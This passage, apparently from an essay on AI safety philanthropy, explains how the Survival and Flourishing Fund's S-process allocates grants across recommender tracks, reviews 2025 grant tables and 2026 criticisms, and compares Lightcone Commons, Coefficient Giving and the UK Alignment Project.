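The S-process is closest to budget shares. If A multiplied every number in the table by 1,000, the grants would be the same, because the program only compares A's options with one another. Believing that the world is at stake therefore doesn't give a recommender more influence over the grants. The fund says that the process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that its grants don't represent the group's average opinion.

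The shares go to people rather than worldviews, though, and Tallinn doesn't fix them in advance. He can read a recommender's reasoning before deciding how much to defer, which resembles Ngo's idea of weighting worldviews by the quality of their advice. His curves also let the value of deferring to one person fall as that person's budget grows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much the final amounts can differ from the plan.

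| Source of the recommendation | Original estimate | Final amount |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track, six recommenders | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track, three recommenders | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track, three recommenders | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | | $3.58 million |

The Freedom Track is meant to find ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track to find ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. In practice, the recommenders often crossed these boundaries. The three people on the Freedom Track directed about 41% of the money, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million, or 3% of the total.

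The Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated participant that averages everybody's curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence. About a tenth of the money therefore went through something like a blended model. The grants below, in thousands of dollars, show how its recommendations could differ from those of the tracks.

| Organisation and its work | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean | Total |
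|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, campaigning for a halt | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| SecureDNA, screening orders for DNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| FAR AI, technical safety research | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| METR, testing AI capabilities | 192 | 265 | 15 | 76 | 548 |
| Timaeus, interpretability | 80 | 195 | 0 | 1 | 276 |

MIRI got 97% of its recommended funding from the Freedom Track and none from the average. Because returns diminish, it might have got some from the average if the Freedom Track had not already funded it. FAR AI got nearly three-quarters of its money from the average, which suggests that many recommenders thought fairly well of it but had other favourites.

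### Strain in the 2026 rounds

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million, with $10–20 million for the Main Track and $2–4 million for each of the other two tracks. It also announced separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Tallinn's priorities cover both sides of the alignment dispute. In the post *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026), one of the year's recommenders, divides them into "restrictive" work, such as limits on training runs and a global off switch, and "constructive" work, such as AI systems with measurable safety guarantees. The track budgets do not set a share for either kind.

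Another of that year's recommenders published a critical account in July, *SFF is very suboptimal*. It supports the basic idea of letting several perspectives each fund their best options, but argues that the curves often misrepresent what people think. It reports that one experienced recommender's curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and that the recommender changed them after a colleague disagreed. A commenter who may have been that recommender thought the figure made more sense in context, but agreed with the criticism overall.

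Recommenders also had little time. The fund told them to expect 30 hours of work, and there were about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before. The fund replied that recommenders had to skim every application but form opinions on only 50. Zvi found the specific criticisms valid and said the process was clearly breaking down under the number of applications, but he still viewed it positively overall.

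These problems matter for any rule that relies on marginal values. A recommender can easily say that a campaign deserves $5 million, but the S-process requires a curve showing how the value of each extra dollar falls as the grant grows. If the recommender draws that curve badly, the grants will be based on wrong inputs even though the program calculates them correctly.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, launched a multi-funder version of the process in July. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. He provisionally listed $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. The evaluators include Yudkowsky and Soares. Funders can follow any of the evaluators or choose projects themselves.

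When two participants want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $10 million and would fund a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would go up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and the second pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The first pays about $67,000 and the second about $83,000.

Nobody can veto anyone else's grant. This protects unpopular worldviews but, like fixed shares, it also lets funders pay for projects that work against each other. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, so they gain by persuading funders to defer to them.

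### Coefficient Giving and the Alignment Project

Professional staff make the grants at Coefficient Giving. The page *Coefficient Giving* from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, lists programme officers for technical AI safety and describes two ways of finding projects. In passive grantmaking, staff assess incoming proposals and help write calls for more. In active grantmaking, they look for gaps, interview outside experts, write up how important, neglected and tractable a project is, and encourage suitable people to do it.

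Judging a project by importance, neglectedness and tractability is an informal way of estimating how much good the next dollar would do, so it is closest to maximising expected value. But it doesn't specify how a programme officer should count a project that looks excellent on one view of alignment and useless on another. Coefficient Giving's statement on diversifying among broad worldviews doesn't either.

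Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research offered about $40 million and listed 21 research areas. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched its Alignment Project the same year with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million. The project invited proposals from fields including complexity theory, economics and interpretability, and takes advice from outside experts. Neither call specified a budget share for each research agenda or a weight for each view of how hard alignment is.

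Both calls were for research, so a campaign for a halt could not compete in either. A funder who sets up a research programme answers the largest question in the worked example before comparing any proposals. Tallinn's recommenders could at least compare MIRI with an interpretability group in the same round.

Individual grants can also be large relative to these calls. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). One grant of that size could change an agenda's share of the field's money more than a round of small ones.

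### Why grants don't reveal credences

The relative sizes of SFF's 2025 grants don't measure how credible Tallinn finds the hard-alignment view. SFF recommended almost six times as much for MIRI as for Timaeus, but about $1.4 million of MIRI's $1.6 million was a pledge to match other people's donations, so MIRI had to raise money elsewhere to receive it. The Main Track's small contribution may not reflect a low opinion of MIRI, because two of its six recommenders, Soares and Malo Bourgon, work there and may have had to stand aside.

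Estimates of how extra money would be divided can also differ greatly from the original grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) used the same curves to simulate a larger budget. Of an extra $5 million, MIRI would have received $30,000 and METR $220,000. Of an extra $15 million, MIRI would have received $160,000 and METR $1.21 million. MIRI's original recommendation was about three times METR's, but METR would have received more than seven times as much as MIRI from either increase.

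Other funders' choices affect the grants too. *SFF is very suboptimal* explains that Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, often prefers that other donors support projects it can't or won't fund, rather than add to ones it already funds in full. An SFF recommender who thinks highly of interpretability might therefore give it nothing if its best groups have enough money. The post also reports that SFF tried eligibility policies meant to avoid funding a large proportion of advocacy projects. Under such a policy, a halt campaign could lose funding even if every recommender's credence in the hard-alignment view rose.
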